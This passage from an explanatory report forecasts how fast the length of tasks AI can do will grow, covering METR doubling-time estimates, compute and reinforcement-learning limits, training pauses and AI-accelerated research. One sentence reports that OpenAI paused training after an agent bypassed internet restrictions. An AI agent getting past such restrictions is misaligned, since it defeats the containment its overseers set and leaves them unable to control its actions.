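Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling to the forecast whatever the target, but an error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it matters more for distant targets. The choice of tasks alone can cause such an error. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4's horizon came out shorter and GPT-5's 55% longer. At the faster rate, going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of a working year would take about six months less.

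### What could bend the line

Compute is the most predictable limit, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of AI chips for ever. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the combined benchmark index imply that if growth in training compute slowed from 5-fold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip supply grows, yearly progress would fall by about a fifth, provided algorithms kept improving as before. If growth in task length slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 4.5, and AI would be able to do one-year tasks about five months later.

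A slowdown could also come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer using 1% of its compute for this training can increase it tenfold by shifting another 9%, but one already using half can at most double it. METR's November growth rate was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not clearly begun.

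A pause in training shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If every leading developer paused for three months, the horizon on any later date would be 44% shorter than without the pause. A pause at one company has a smaller effect, because the best model can come from a competitor.

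AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the doubling time. Davidson's version of Cotra's model, which added this effect, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. If the whole industry now doubled its pace, as METR's staff judged that Anthropic had, the doubling time would fall from the measured 3.6 months to 1.8, and a 40-hour horizon would grow to a working year in about ten months. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The 3.6-month figure also already includes some of the acceleration, so halving it would partly count it twice.
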